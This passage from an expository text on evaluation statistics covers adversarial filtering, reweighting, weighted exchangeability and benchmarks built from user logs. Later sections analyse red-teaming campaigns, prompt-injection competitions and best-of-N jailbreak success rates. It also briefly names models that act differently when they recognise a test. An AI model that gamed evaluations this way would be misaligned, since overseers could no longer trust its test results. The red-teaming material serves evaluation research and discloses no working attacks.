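Dropping copies still makes statistical sense because versions of one template form a cluster. An evaluator can test one version and record how often the template occurred. Counting each easy task nine times and each hard task once brings the score back to 88.5%.

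### Keeping what earlier models got wrong

Adversarial filtering selects test material that an existing model gets wrong. An early and influential case is HellaSwag, where a model must choose which of four endings best continues a description of an event. One ending comes from the source text, and a language model wrote the other three. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) split the data at random, trained a classifier on one part to tell real endings from generated ones, and replaced the generated endings that it easily spotted in the other part. They repeated this with new splits. The classifier was BERT-Large, a leading model of the time.

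The researchers also filtered the items to make them easier for people. Crowd workers marked generated endings that sounded realistic, and the researchers replaced those endings and kept the descriptions on which workers agreed most. On items from video captions, human accuracy rose from 60% to 94%. In the finished benchmark, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%. The gap is real, but we can infer little from its size about ordinary text, because one filter lowered the machine's score and the other raised the human one. On SWAG, an earlier version of the test with weaker filtering, BERT-Large had scored 86.7% and people about 88%.

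HellaSwag's random splits treat all descriptions alike, so its shuffled items can be exchangeable with one another. But they aren't exchangeable with the prompts people use in practice, which don't come with wrong endings that an algorithm selected to fool BERT-Large.

People wrote the difficult items in ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a passage supports, contradicts or leaves open a given statement. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a passage and a label and asked for a statement that a model would label wrongly. The writer saw the model's answer at once and could try again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. The test sets include only statements that fooled the model and whose labels other people confirmed. The target model was BERT in round 1 and a group of RoBERTa models, a stronger successor, in each of rounds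 2 and 3.

In round 1, BERT gave about 70% of the statements the label their writers intended. None of those statements could enter the test set, so BERT's score on it was zero by construction. The table compares BERT with a RoBERTa model trained on the same two datasets. MNLI is one of those datasets, and its test items were not filtered this way.

| Model | MNLI | Round 1 (fooled BERT) | Round 2 (fooled RoBERTa) | Round 3 (fooled RoBERTa) |
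|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa leads BERT by 4 points on MNLI and by 48 points on the ANLI items that fooled BERT, but trails it on the items that fooled RoBERTa. BERT's score of zero on the items that fooled it is an extreme case, since they came from attacking the model under test, but the reversal in the later rounds shows that the choice of opponent model affects comparisons more generally. Items may be exchangeable within a round, but ANLI as a whole is at best partially exchangeable because the opponents and passage sources changed between rounds.

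Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined this effect with 18 models and four datasets. They filtered each dataset with AFLite, an algorithm that trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the items and removes the items that most of the classifiers get right. They did this separately with each model, then tested all 18 models on the remaining items. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

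The rankings also changed with the choice of filter. Some of this was noise, because the scores all fell between 35% and 45%, so small differences could change the order. But nearly every model dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained model as it did, and none rose, whereas noise alone would have moved some of them up.

Filtering also raises the share of items with wrong official answers. On the two datasets with records of individual annotators' labels, Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger models left items on which annotators agreed less. Some of these items may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled, and a good model is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. In the running example, suppose that 1% of easy tasks have a wrong official answer and that the filter keeps 60% of those, as it does with hard tasks. These mislabelled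 tasks would then make up about 5% of the benchmark.

### Inverse-probability weights

An evaluator who knows the filter's chances can undo its effect on the average. She gives each item a weight w equal to one divided by its chance of being kept, and reports

Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

where s_i is the score on item i. An easy task that survived a 5% chance counts as 20 tasks, since about 19 others like it did not survive. A hard task counts as 1.67.

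| | Easy | Hard | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks in use | 90% | 10% | 88.5% |
| Chance of being kept | 5% | 60% | |
| Share of the benchmark | 43% | 57% | 57.9% |
| Weight per item | 20 | 1.67 | |
| Share of the total weight | 90% | 10% | 88.5% |

Weighting usually reduces precision. The standard measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw². For the 1,000 filtered items it is 9,524² / 173,016, or about 524, so the benchmark provides roughly as much information as 524 tasks drawn at random from use.

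That figure depends only on the weights. It is right for a model that does equally well on both kinds of task, but too low for the model in the example, because easy items carry most of the weight and their scores vary little at a 95% success rate. The standard error of the weighted score is about 1.0 point, almost the same as for 1,000 tasks drawn at random from use, whereas 524 such tasks would give 1.4 points. An evaluator should therefore compute the standard error from the scores and treat 524 as a rough warning.

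Weights work best when the evaluator controls the selection. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a deployed system that checks the quality of online content and passes most items without human review. Its operators audit some of the passed items, record each item's chance of being audited, and weight the results by one over that chance to estimate how many bad items the system misses. They also *clip* the weights, replacing any above a limit with the limit itself. Clipping makes an estimate more stable but biases it. In the running example, a limit of 10 would give easy tasks half their proper weight, and the estimate would be 83.2%.

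An evaluator who doesn't know each task's chance of selection but does know the mix of tasks she wants can use *post-stratification*, which weights each kind of task by its target share divided by its share of the benchmark. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used it after rewriting benchmark prompts in the styles of different people. A check that each rewrite kept the original meaning removed some prompts more often than others, which could have changed the difficulty of the set. The paper therefore sorted the original prompts into ten groups by the tested models' average performance and used weights to restore each group's original share. Its target was the original benchmark, so the correction doesn't bring the scores any closer to performance in actual use. As Siska and colleagues point out, the right target varies with the application.

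### Weighted exchangeability

The theory behind these corrections is a generalisation of de Finetti's theorem. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences*, call a list of observations *weighted exchangeable* if its joint probability has the form

P(x₁, …, x_n) = λ₁(x₁) × … × λ_n(x_n) × g(x₁, …, x_n)

where g stays the same under every reordering. Each λ_i is a known weight function that is positive for every possible observation. If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary exchangeability. An endless sequence is weighted exchangeable if every finite opening stretch is.

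In the example, a benchmark item's weights are the filter's chances of keeping it, λ(easy) = 0.05 and λ(hard) = 0.6, and a user's prompt has λ = 1 for both. For one of each, the probability that the benchmark item is easy and the user's prompt is hard is 0.429 × 0.1 = 0.043. The probability of the reverse is 0.571 × 0.9 = 0.514, twelve times as much, so the two are not exchangeable. But dividing the first probability by 0.05 and the second by 0.6 gives 0.857 both times, so the filter accounts for the whole difference.

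An evaluator can therefore place benchmark items and users' prompts in a single sequence if she judges that they would be exchangeable apart from a selection whose effect she knows. This is a weaker and more believable form of premise 3, because it doesn't require the items and prompts to be alike. If the observations are pairs of a task and a score, and the weights depend on the task alone, she must also judge that the response rule f is the same for both. Statisticians call this situation *covariate shift*.

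The weighted counterpart of de Finetti's theorem then represents the sequence in two steps. One draws a base distribution P from a mixing measure and then draws each observation independently from P, reweighted by that position's λ:

(P ∘ λ_i)(A) = ∫_A λ_i dP / ∫ λ_i dP

With the weights in the example, users' prompts come from P and benchmark items from the filtered version of P. The formula for Q_kept is a special case.

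Unlike the original theorem, this one does not hold for all weights. For observations with two possible values, such as easy and hard, Lauritzen had found the exact condition in 1988:

Σ min{λ_i(easy), λ_i(hard)} / max{λ_i(easy), λ_i(hard)} = ∞

where the sum runs over all positions i. In the example, each benchmark item adds 1/12 and each user's prompt adds 1, so the sum grows without limit and the theorem holds.

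The theorem can fail if the filter keeps getting stricter. Barber and colleagues give a counterexample, restated here for benchmarks. Suppose λ_i(hard) is always 1 but λ_i(easy) halves at every position, from ½ to ¼ to ⅛ and so on, so that the easy weights sum to only 1. Suppose also that an evaluator is certain exactly one easy task will ever appear, in position i with probability 2⁻ⁱ. Dividing these probabilities by the easy weights gives every position the same value, so her probabilities are weighted exchangeable. But no mixture of independent draws with these weights can guarantee exactly one easy task. An evaluator who tightened a live benchmark this quickly could not rely on the theorem, however carefully she recorded the filter's chances.

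With more than two kinds of task, a similar condition is sufficient, namely that the ratio of the smallest weight to the largest sums to infinity over all positions. This always holds if the weights stay between two fixed positive limits. Barber and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient condition for finitely many kinds, but the exact condition for infinitely many is an open question. They prove that a weighted law of large numbers holds whenever the weighted theorem does, so suitably weighted frequencies converge to the right distribution.

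*Finite and Infinite Weighted Exchangeable Sequences* (Tang, 2023) bounds the error of treating a finite weighted exchangeable list as a mixture. The bound grows as the weights spread out. For one user's prompt and one benchmark item, from a list of that prompt and 1,000 benchmark items, the bound is about 0.012, compared with 0.001 without the filter. With weights this uneven, the bound soon becomes useless for longer stretches of the list, although Tang does not know whether it could be made less dependent on the weights.

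### Where the weights fail

All of this assumes the evaluator knows the chances of selection, which few benchmark makers record. If the filter really kept 5% of easy tasks but she believed it kept 10%, her weighted estimate would be 83.2%. If she believed it kept 2.5%, her estimate would be 91.6%.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests weighting in another field, where analysts use the records of an old rule for allocating a fixed number of places to judge a new rule. Weighting had a bias of more than 10% in 6.3% of the conditions tested when the selection chances were exact, and in 37% to 63% when they were estimated, depending on the method of estimation. The effective sample size was not a reliable sign of this bias, because an estimate that assigns nearly the same chance to every case produces nearly equal weights, and so a large effective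 sample size, even if the true chances are extreme. Methods that also predict each outcome from the features of the case, and use the weights only to correct the predictions, were almost unaffected. A benchmark evaluator could do the same by predicting scores from the type, length and source of each task.

Weights can't correct for kinds of task that the filter removes entirely, because the correction divides by a task's chance of being kept, which is zero for those tasks. The theory excludes this case by requiring positive weights. If the filter in the example had removed every easy task, the benchmark score would be 30%, and the deployment score could be anything from 3% to 93%, depending on how the model does on easy tasks. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that adversarial filtering can remove whole skills. If the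 filter model has already mastered a skill, the finished benchmark may not test it, even though the task requires it.

Weighting also fails, less obviously, when the tested model shares the filter model's weaknesses. Suppose the 5% of easy tasks that survived are the ones the filter model got wrong, and the tested model, trained on similar data, succeeds on only 60% of them instead of 95%. Its raw score is 43%. Weighting raises this to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 30% = 57%, which is still 31.5 points too low. Correct weights for the two types cannot fix this, because the surviving easy tasks no longer represent easy tasks as a whole.

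Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive an identity that makes the problem precise. Let K be 1 if the filter keeps a task and 0 otherwise. For any score s,

(average s among kept tasks) − (average s among all tasks) = Cov(s, K) / P(K = 1)

In the original example this is −0.0322/0.105, or −30.6 points. Part of the covariance comes from differences between types and part from differences within them. Weighting by type can correct for the first part, but it does not remove a connection between success and survival within a type.

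Pan and Pan's own data show how large the remainder can be. They test whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by altering a step of an arithmetic problem and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Some researchers run such tests only on problems the model first answered correctly, so the filter depends on the tested model's own success. For the language model GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems, this filter raised the share of appropriate changes by 7.4 percentage points. Pan and Pan also had results for the discarded problems, so they could split this increase into its two parts. Differences between problems with different numbers of operations, their measure of difficulty, accounted for 42.8% of the increase. The remaining 57.2% arose among problems with the same number of operations.

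The most direct remedy is to test some of the discarded tasks. In the example, the tested model would succeed on about 97 of a random sample of 100 discarded easy tasks, which would show the evaluator that its 60% on the tasks that passed the filter was unrepresentative. She could also have the filter keep a small random share of the tasks it would otherwise reject, so that every task has a nonzero, recorded chance of being kept.

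### Benchmarks drawn from real use

Some evaluators try to avoid the problem by starting from logs of what people actually ask, which helps only if they don't then select heavily. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes WildBench as 1,024 challenging tasks taken from more than a million logged chats, so the filter determines how difficult the tasks are, even though they come from users. About 70% of the prompts in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of models that grade other models' answers, are previously unseen queries from real users, but its makers sorted these by quality and subject and kept those that fitted its categories.

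Three benchmarks from 2026 draw on people's working sessions with AI agents. Brueckner and colleagues used sessions from K-Dense Web, a service for scientists. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one organisation's sessions with OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three months of office work at an AI start-up with more than 100 employees.

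| Benchmark | Real requests at the start | Tasks in the benchmark | Best score at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Bench | about 18,000 sessions | 178 | 8.04 out of 10 |
| RealClawBench | 76,155 sessions | 281 | 65.8% |
| EnterpriseClawBench | 5,291 tasks | 852 | 0.663 out of 1, on a subset of 120 |

K-Bench comes closest to a random sample. Brueckner and colleagues drew 200 sessions uniformly at random and used each user's first message word for word, with any attached files. They ran nine models on every task, and three language models graded the results. The 95% interval for the best model, 7.80 to 8.23, accounts for chance variation in which sessions were drawn, and the random sampling it assumes did take place.

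But they dropped 22 of the 200 sessions because at least one model refused the request. That kept the comparison fair but made the population depend on which models took part, since a tenth, more cautious model could have removed further tasks. The missing results also add uncertainty that no confidence interval covers. Every model failed the same 22 of the 178 remaining tasks (12.4%), but among all 200, the share that no model could solve could be anywhere from 11% to 22%.

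The response rule in the test may also differ from the one in deployment. The models in K-Bench worked without the databases and specialised tools that K-Dense Web gives its users, and they received no follow-up messages. Even a perfect sample of first requests would therefore not give the service's deployment score. Brueckner and colleagues add that "traffic is not a random sample of science", because the sessions come from one company's customers.

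RealClawBench needed much heavier selection, because Lv and colleagues wanted a program to check every result. They rebuilt the files and software that each task required and rewrote the request so that it could stand alone. Cleaning and quality checks reduced 76,155 sessions to 6,995, and the need for automatic scoring reduced those to 5,260. Sampling and a final review left 281. Common kinds of task kept roughly their share of real use, while rare kinds received a guaranteed minimum. To undo this quota, Lv and colleagues define a second score that weights each category by its share of the logged sessions:

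S = Σ_c p(c) × (pass rate in category c)

This is post-stratification towards actual use, but the main ranking uses the unweighted pass rate. How much the weights could matter depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 14 tested, passed between 58.7% and 70.1% of tasks in each of five broad types, so no mix of those types could move its score outside that range. For Gemma 4 31B, the range was 25.1% to 56.1%.

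Lv and colleagues compared the final tasks with the original sessions by type and by the number of user messages, available tools and tool calls, and found only small differences on all four. In a separate comparison of task categories, the total variation distance from real use was 0.27, which means that 27% of the tasks would have to change category for the mix to match. The distance for SWE-bench, a popular set of software problems, was 0.80.

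Similarity on these measures doesn't show that the surviving tasks are as difficult as the discarded ones. The process tends to remove or simplify tasks that depend on private services, passwords or the state of a graphical interface, and it rejects those that call for subjective judgement. A request to fix a script may belong to the same category as a request to fix a script that connects to a company's payment system, but only the first is likely to survive. Category weights don't correct for that difference, for the same reason that they failed with the surviving easy tasks above.

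EnterpriseClawBench, built from a single log of office work, shows how much a further selection can change a score. Zhong and colleagues removed tasks that had unrecoverable files, depended on the network or made no sense on their own. They ran their main comparison on a hand-checked subset of 120 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working through an agent program called DeepAgents, scored between 0.62 and 0.64 on that subset but 0.749 on all 852 tasks. A difference of at least 0.1 is hard to attribute to chance in drawing 120 tasks. The subset may contain harder tasks, or the checking may have changed the tasks or their scoring rules.

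Logs are also incomplete before anyone filters them. They contain only what people thought worth asking of a particular system, so someone who gave up on it after two bad answers contributes two requests, and someone who never expected it to handle spreadsheets contributes none about them. If a better model changes those expectations, users will send prompts that had no chance of appearing in the old log, and reweighting the logged prompts cannot account for them.

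## Test sets built by attacking the model

Logs of ordinary use contain few determined attempts to make a model misbehave, so developers pay people, or program other models, to make such attempts, which they call *red-teaming*. A tester writes a prompt, reads the answer and chooses the next prompt based on it, often stopping as soon as the model fails. The prompts can then become a benchmark, and the share of attacks that made the model fail is called the *attack success rate*.

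*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes such an exercise at OpenAI, in which 127 remote workers tried to make language models break rules that outrank the user's requests, such as an instruction to keep a PIN secret. A *campaign* is all of one tester's attempts at one task. Campaigns against GPT-5-Mini averaged 33 attempts. Testers succeeded in 36.2% of these campaigns but in only 1.5% of single attempts, so the attack success rate for the same model and testers depends heavily on whether it is calculated per campaign or per attempt.

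### Order and stopping rules

Suppose a tester knows two styles of attack. On this model, style A works 10% of the time and style B works 30% of the time, regardless of earlier results. She starts with A, repeats a style that has just worked and switches after a refusal. "Success, refusal" has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, but "refusal, success" has probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The results are therefore not exchangeable, even though the model's response rule f never changes. Each answer influences the choice of the next prompt, so the prompts don't come from one fixed task distribution Q.

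Stopping at the first success breaks exchangeability even if the tester picks every prompt at random. She can record "refusal, refusal, success", but never "success, refusal, refusal", because she would have stopped after the first attempt. The rule can also distort estimates of the success rate. Suppose every attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, and many testers each stop at their first success and report one divided by their number of attempts. Their reports will average about 4.7%, because a tester who succeeds on her first attempt reports 100%. Dividing all the testers' successes by all their attempts gives about 1%.

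If de Finetti's evaluator judges the infinite sequence of possible attempts exchangeable, stopping at the first success doesn't by itself change her forecast. For a given attack success rate p, a record that ends with its first success at attempt n has probability p(1 − p)^(n−1). A series of n attempts planned in advance, with its only success at the end, has the same probability, so she makes the same forecast in both cases. Choosing prompts adaptively is a bigger problem, because then even the infinite sequence isn't exchangeable.

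Evaluators who use ordinary confidence intervals do have to account for when they stop testing. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated 2,000 leaderboard entries from game-playing agents with no true effect. Stopping at the first favourable result produced a false finding for 61% of them, after a median of 59 hands. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) recommends *group sequential testing*, in which evaluators plan when to check the data and hold each check to a stricter standard, which keeps the overall risk of a false finding at the chosen level. This does not correct for how testers choose their prompts.

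### Three hundred random prompts

If each random prompt independently has a 1% chance of making the model fail, the probability of no failures in 300 prompts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The probability of at least one failure is therefore about 95%.

Suppose that 300 random prompts produce no failures. If the failure rate were above about 1%, the probability of this result would be below 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. A 1% rate would still mean 10,000 failures over a million prompts. The same equation, (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, gives 300 random prompts about a 95% chance of exposing a failure that occurs 1% of the time, but the test provides little information about much rarer failures.

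As with perfect scores on a benchmark, the forecast depends heavily on F. With a uniform F, an evaluator would expect about 3,300 failures in the next million prompts and would put the chance of no failures at 0.03%. Haldane's F raises that chance to 99.7%.

Rare failures become likely at the scale of actual use. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts has a 3% chance of appearing in 300 prompts, but would occur about 100 times in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it hasn't done so, and use the ten highest estimates to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

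The work by Jones and colleagues is useful evidence about rare failures, but they had a language model write all the prompts independently from a fixed instruction. They also assume that test prompts and prompts in use have the same distribution. Their misuse forecasts concern attackers who don't adapt, but a tester who learns from each answer can reach prompts that the fixed instruction would almost never produce.

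### Statistical power and resemblance to real use

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks which conclusions safety benchmarks are large enough to support. In one calculation, a test compares a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts with one that does so for 0.5%. The test's *power* is the probability that it detects this difference.

| Test set | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
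|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

An evaluator would need about 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power. None of the eight test sets in the study is nearly that large, though half have enough power when the worse model's harm rate is 8%. These harm rates are assumptions, and the sets measure different things. XSTest, for example, checks whether models refuse harmless requests. The percentages therefore describe what tests of these sizes could detect, not how good the benchmarks are.

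Putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate takes fewer prompts than comparing two models. If the true rate is 1%, 299 prompts keep the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%. If it is 0.1%, this takes about 3,000 prompts, and AdvBench's 520 would all produce harmless answers 59% of the time.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed harm. With 520 prompts and possible rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. One harmful answer also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a rate of 1% predicts about five harmful answers. Since both results favour the lower rate in this example, the clean record does not outweigh evidence of danger.

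All these figures treat prompts as approximately independent trials, and they apply to deployment only if the test prompts are representative of those in deployment. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chats. Average word-overlap similarity was 0.18 within the benchmarks and 0.057 between the benchmarks and the real queries. With a measure based on meaning, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055.

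This is good evidence that the benchmarks aren't random samples of ordinary use, but the ratio alone doesn't show that they lie outside it. Questions about tax law, for example, are a narrow part of ordinary use, and they would also be more similar to each other than to everything else people ask. Kaur notes a limitation that matters more for safety, which is that the real queries come from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't measure how far the benchmarks are from hostile users' prompts. The benchmarks could be far from ordinary use and close to real attacks, as their designers intend. Testing this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

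### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate depends on the tester's skill and budget as well as on the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. The study used the best of 392 responses to each request for its own method, but only a single response for the rival. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

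They also tested repetition alone by sending 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published attack methods had reached 88% on that model, although with a slightly different judge of success.

If each attempt starts afresh, de Finetti's formula applies to repeated attempts at a randomly picked request, and the mixing measure is the distribution of success probabilities across requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes this is a beta distribution and counts a request as broken if any attempt works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts it as broken only if every attempt works. With the beta distribution that corresponds to an urn with one red and nine black balls, the attack success rate is 10% for one attempt, 53% if at least one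 of ten attempts must work, 92% if at least one of a hundred must work, and 1.8% if both of two must work.

Published figures for one model vary just as widely. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface system without extra safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. If each attempt on the graphical system had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost never all fail, so some targets there were probably much harder than others.

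The instructions given to testers also affect the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave one attacking model, using one method, 45 versions of the instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. That comparison is partly confounded because whether examples appeared depended on which of five original templates the instructions came from. But the researchers did assign the type of harm named in the instructions, and a typical change of harm type changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model.

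The judge's errors can also make two equally vulnerable models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and a judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. The measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

### Claims that don't need exchangeability

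Red-teaming can prove that a failure exists. If a model reveals a secret PIN once, it is capable of revealing it, regardless of how the tester found the prompt or when she stopped testing. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". The evaluator still has to check that the answer was a failure, and should rerun the prompt to see how often it works. When Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks from a public competition, many were unreliable even against the model they had originally worked on (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

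Reruns of a fixed prompt also give a lower bound on the worst case, meaning the highest failure probability of any prompt. If one prompt makes the model fail in half of a long series of reruns, the worst case is at least about one half. Further searching can raise this bound but never lower it. A search that finds nothing gives no upper bound, because a better tester might have succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues overstate their result when they call their competition's rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. They reason that participants knew more about their targets than real attackers usually would, but real attackers could be more skilled or more persistent. The paper rightly adds that the rates don't measure security in real deployment.

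Models can also be compared under one fixed procedure. In OpenAI's exercise, GPT-5-Mini and two better-defended versions faced the same pool of testers and types of task:

| System | Campaigns | Average attempts per campaign | Successful campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| With extra training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| With extra training and a monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

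Extra training clearly helped, since testers made more attempts and succeeded less often. The evidence that the monitor helped is weaker. If campaigns are independent, the 4.6-point gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance could plausibly explain it.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an audit seeking out difficult cases can't test a model's average performance. They instead test whether any sizeable group of cases has a success rate below a chosen threshold. The auditor may choose a new group after every result and stop at any time.

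Their method works like a series of bets against the model. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the auditor starts with 1 unit of money. A wrong answer multiplies her money by 4, and a right answer multiplies it by 2/3. If the model succeeds at least 90% of the time in every group, she can't expect to gain, because 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. The probability that she ever reaches 20 units is then at most 5%. Three wrong answers in five would give her about 28 units, enough to conclude that some group falls short.

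The guarantee requires each case to be a random draw from the chosen group, and the group must make up at least a stated share of the population, such as 5%. A tester who invents her own prompts meets neither condition. Passing the audit also proves little if the auditor is weak. In simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a failing group.

### Campaigns and testers as units

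An evaluator might try to restore exchangeability by treating each campaign as one observation. Attempts within a campaign depend on one another, but if different testers start afresh and don't share what they learn, the order of the campaigns may carry no information. De Finetti's theorem can then apply to the campaigns, just as it can apply to whole conversations when the prompts within them are not exchangeable. Kaur also treats the campaign as the trial, so an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, has run one trial.

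This is a sound repair, but it makes the sample much smaller. The calculations for random prompts now apply to campaigns:

| Conclusion about campaigns | Campaigns needed |
|---|---|
| Success rate below 10%, if none succeeds | 29 |
| Success rate below 5%, if none succeeds | 59 |
| Success rate below 1%, if none succeeds | 299 |
| Fall from 10% to 5%, with 80% power | about 340 per model |
| Fall from 1% to 0.5%, with 80% power | about 3,679 per model |

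The upper bounds are at 95% confidence, and the power calculations use a one-sided test. At 52 attempts per campaign, the average for OpenAI's better-trained model, 299 campaigns would take about 15,500 attempts. Many studies are far smaller. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) had 20 testers, who made 82 attempts, 52 of them successful. Even if all 20 testers had failed, the upper bound on the success rate for similar testers would have been 14%.

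A failed campaign is also weak evidence of safety unless the tester would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model. In Kaur's example, a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the procedure also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 1.5. Evaluators can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model they already know to be unsafe, but Kaur finds that almost no laboratories report this rate.

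Campaigns may not be independent of one another either. OpenAI's 271 campaigns against GPT-5-Mini covered at most 19 types of task, which averages about 14 campaigns per type if there were 19. The usual correction for correlated results divides the number of campaigns by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of campaigns per type and ρ is the correlation between results within a type. If ρ is 0.3, the 271 campaigns are equivalent to only about 54 independent ones for predicting success on new types of task.

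Treating testers as the units avoids counting one person's campaigns as unrelated. Testers can be exchangeable even if they differ greatly in skill, but a few skilled people may then determine the result. Dziemian and colleagues' competition attracted 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. One participant contributed all 63 attacks in a family of near-identical prompts that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Another 464 people might include several such experts or none, and more attempts by the same participants would not show which is more likely.

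The conclusion also applies only to testers like those in the sample. OpenAI divided a bounty among the people who succeeded at each task, which discouraged them from sharing successful attacks and made the campaigns more independent. Outside the test, an attacker may publish a prompt that works, and thousands of others can copy it. The number of failures in use will then depend on how far that prompt spreads as well as on how often independent testers succeed.

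## Leaked test items and models that recognise tests

Attackers' prompts differ from ordinary users' prompts, but a benchmark can also mislead when its tasks match actual use perfectly. The model may do better on a task in the test than on the same task outside it. Suppose simple requests make up 60% of both the test and actual use, and difficult requests make up the rest:

| | Share of test | Share of use | Success in test | Success in use |
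|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 60% | 60% | 95% | 80% |
| Difficult requests | 40% | 40% | 82.5% | 55% |
| All requests | | | 90% | 70% |

The task distribution Q is the same in both places, but there are two response rules:

∫ f_test(t) Q(dt) = 0.90 and ∫ f_use(t) Q(dt) = 0.70

Reweighting changes only Q. Any weighted average of the test results lies between 82.5% and 95%, so no weights can bring the estimate down to 70%. Premise 3, that test scores and scores in use belong to one sequence, therefore fails.

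One possible cause is *leakage*, also called contamination, where test items get into the model's training data. A model that gets 70% of unleaked items right would score 90% if two thirds of the test items had leaked and it had memorised their answers. The other possible cause is that the model behaves differently because something in the test shows that it is a test.

An evaluator could keep a single response rule by treating "published before training" or "looks like a test" as a feature of the task. The problem would then be a difference in Q between test items and real prompts, but reweighting the test items couldn't correct it if every test item had the feature and no real prompt did.

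### The item-order test for leakage

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data for test items. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that doesn't require this access. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that a statistical test tries to reject, is exchangeability. There is no reason for a model that has never seen a benchmark to assign its published order a higher probability than any other order, but a model that has trained on the published file may have memorised which item follows which.

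A language model assigns a probability to any text. The tester joins the items into one long text in their published order and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. She then shuffles the items m times and does the same for each shuffled text. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled texts more probable than the published one) / (m + 1)

If the items are exchangeable and the model has not seen them, the published order is in effect one more shuffle, so it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 99 shuffles, it has a 1% chance of coming first, so coming first gives p = 0.01. The argument needs only a finite exchangeable list of items, not the model's scores, an infinite sequence or a latent distribution.

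This version can't produce a p-value below 1/(m + 1), and the p-value is small only when the model gives the published order a higher probability than nearly every shuffle. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version, which splits the list into blocks of neighbouring items, shuffles within each block, and subtracts the shuffled orders' average log probability from the published order's. For an unexposed model, these differences should average zero, and a t-test checks whether their average is higher. The second version can give extremely small p-values, but its guarantee is only approximate, and the proof assumes i.i.d. items.

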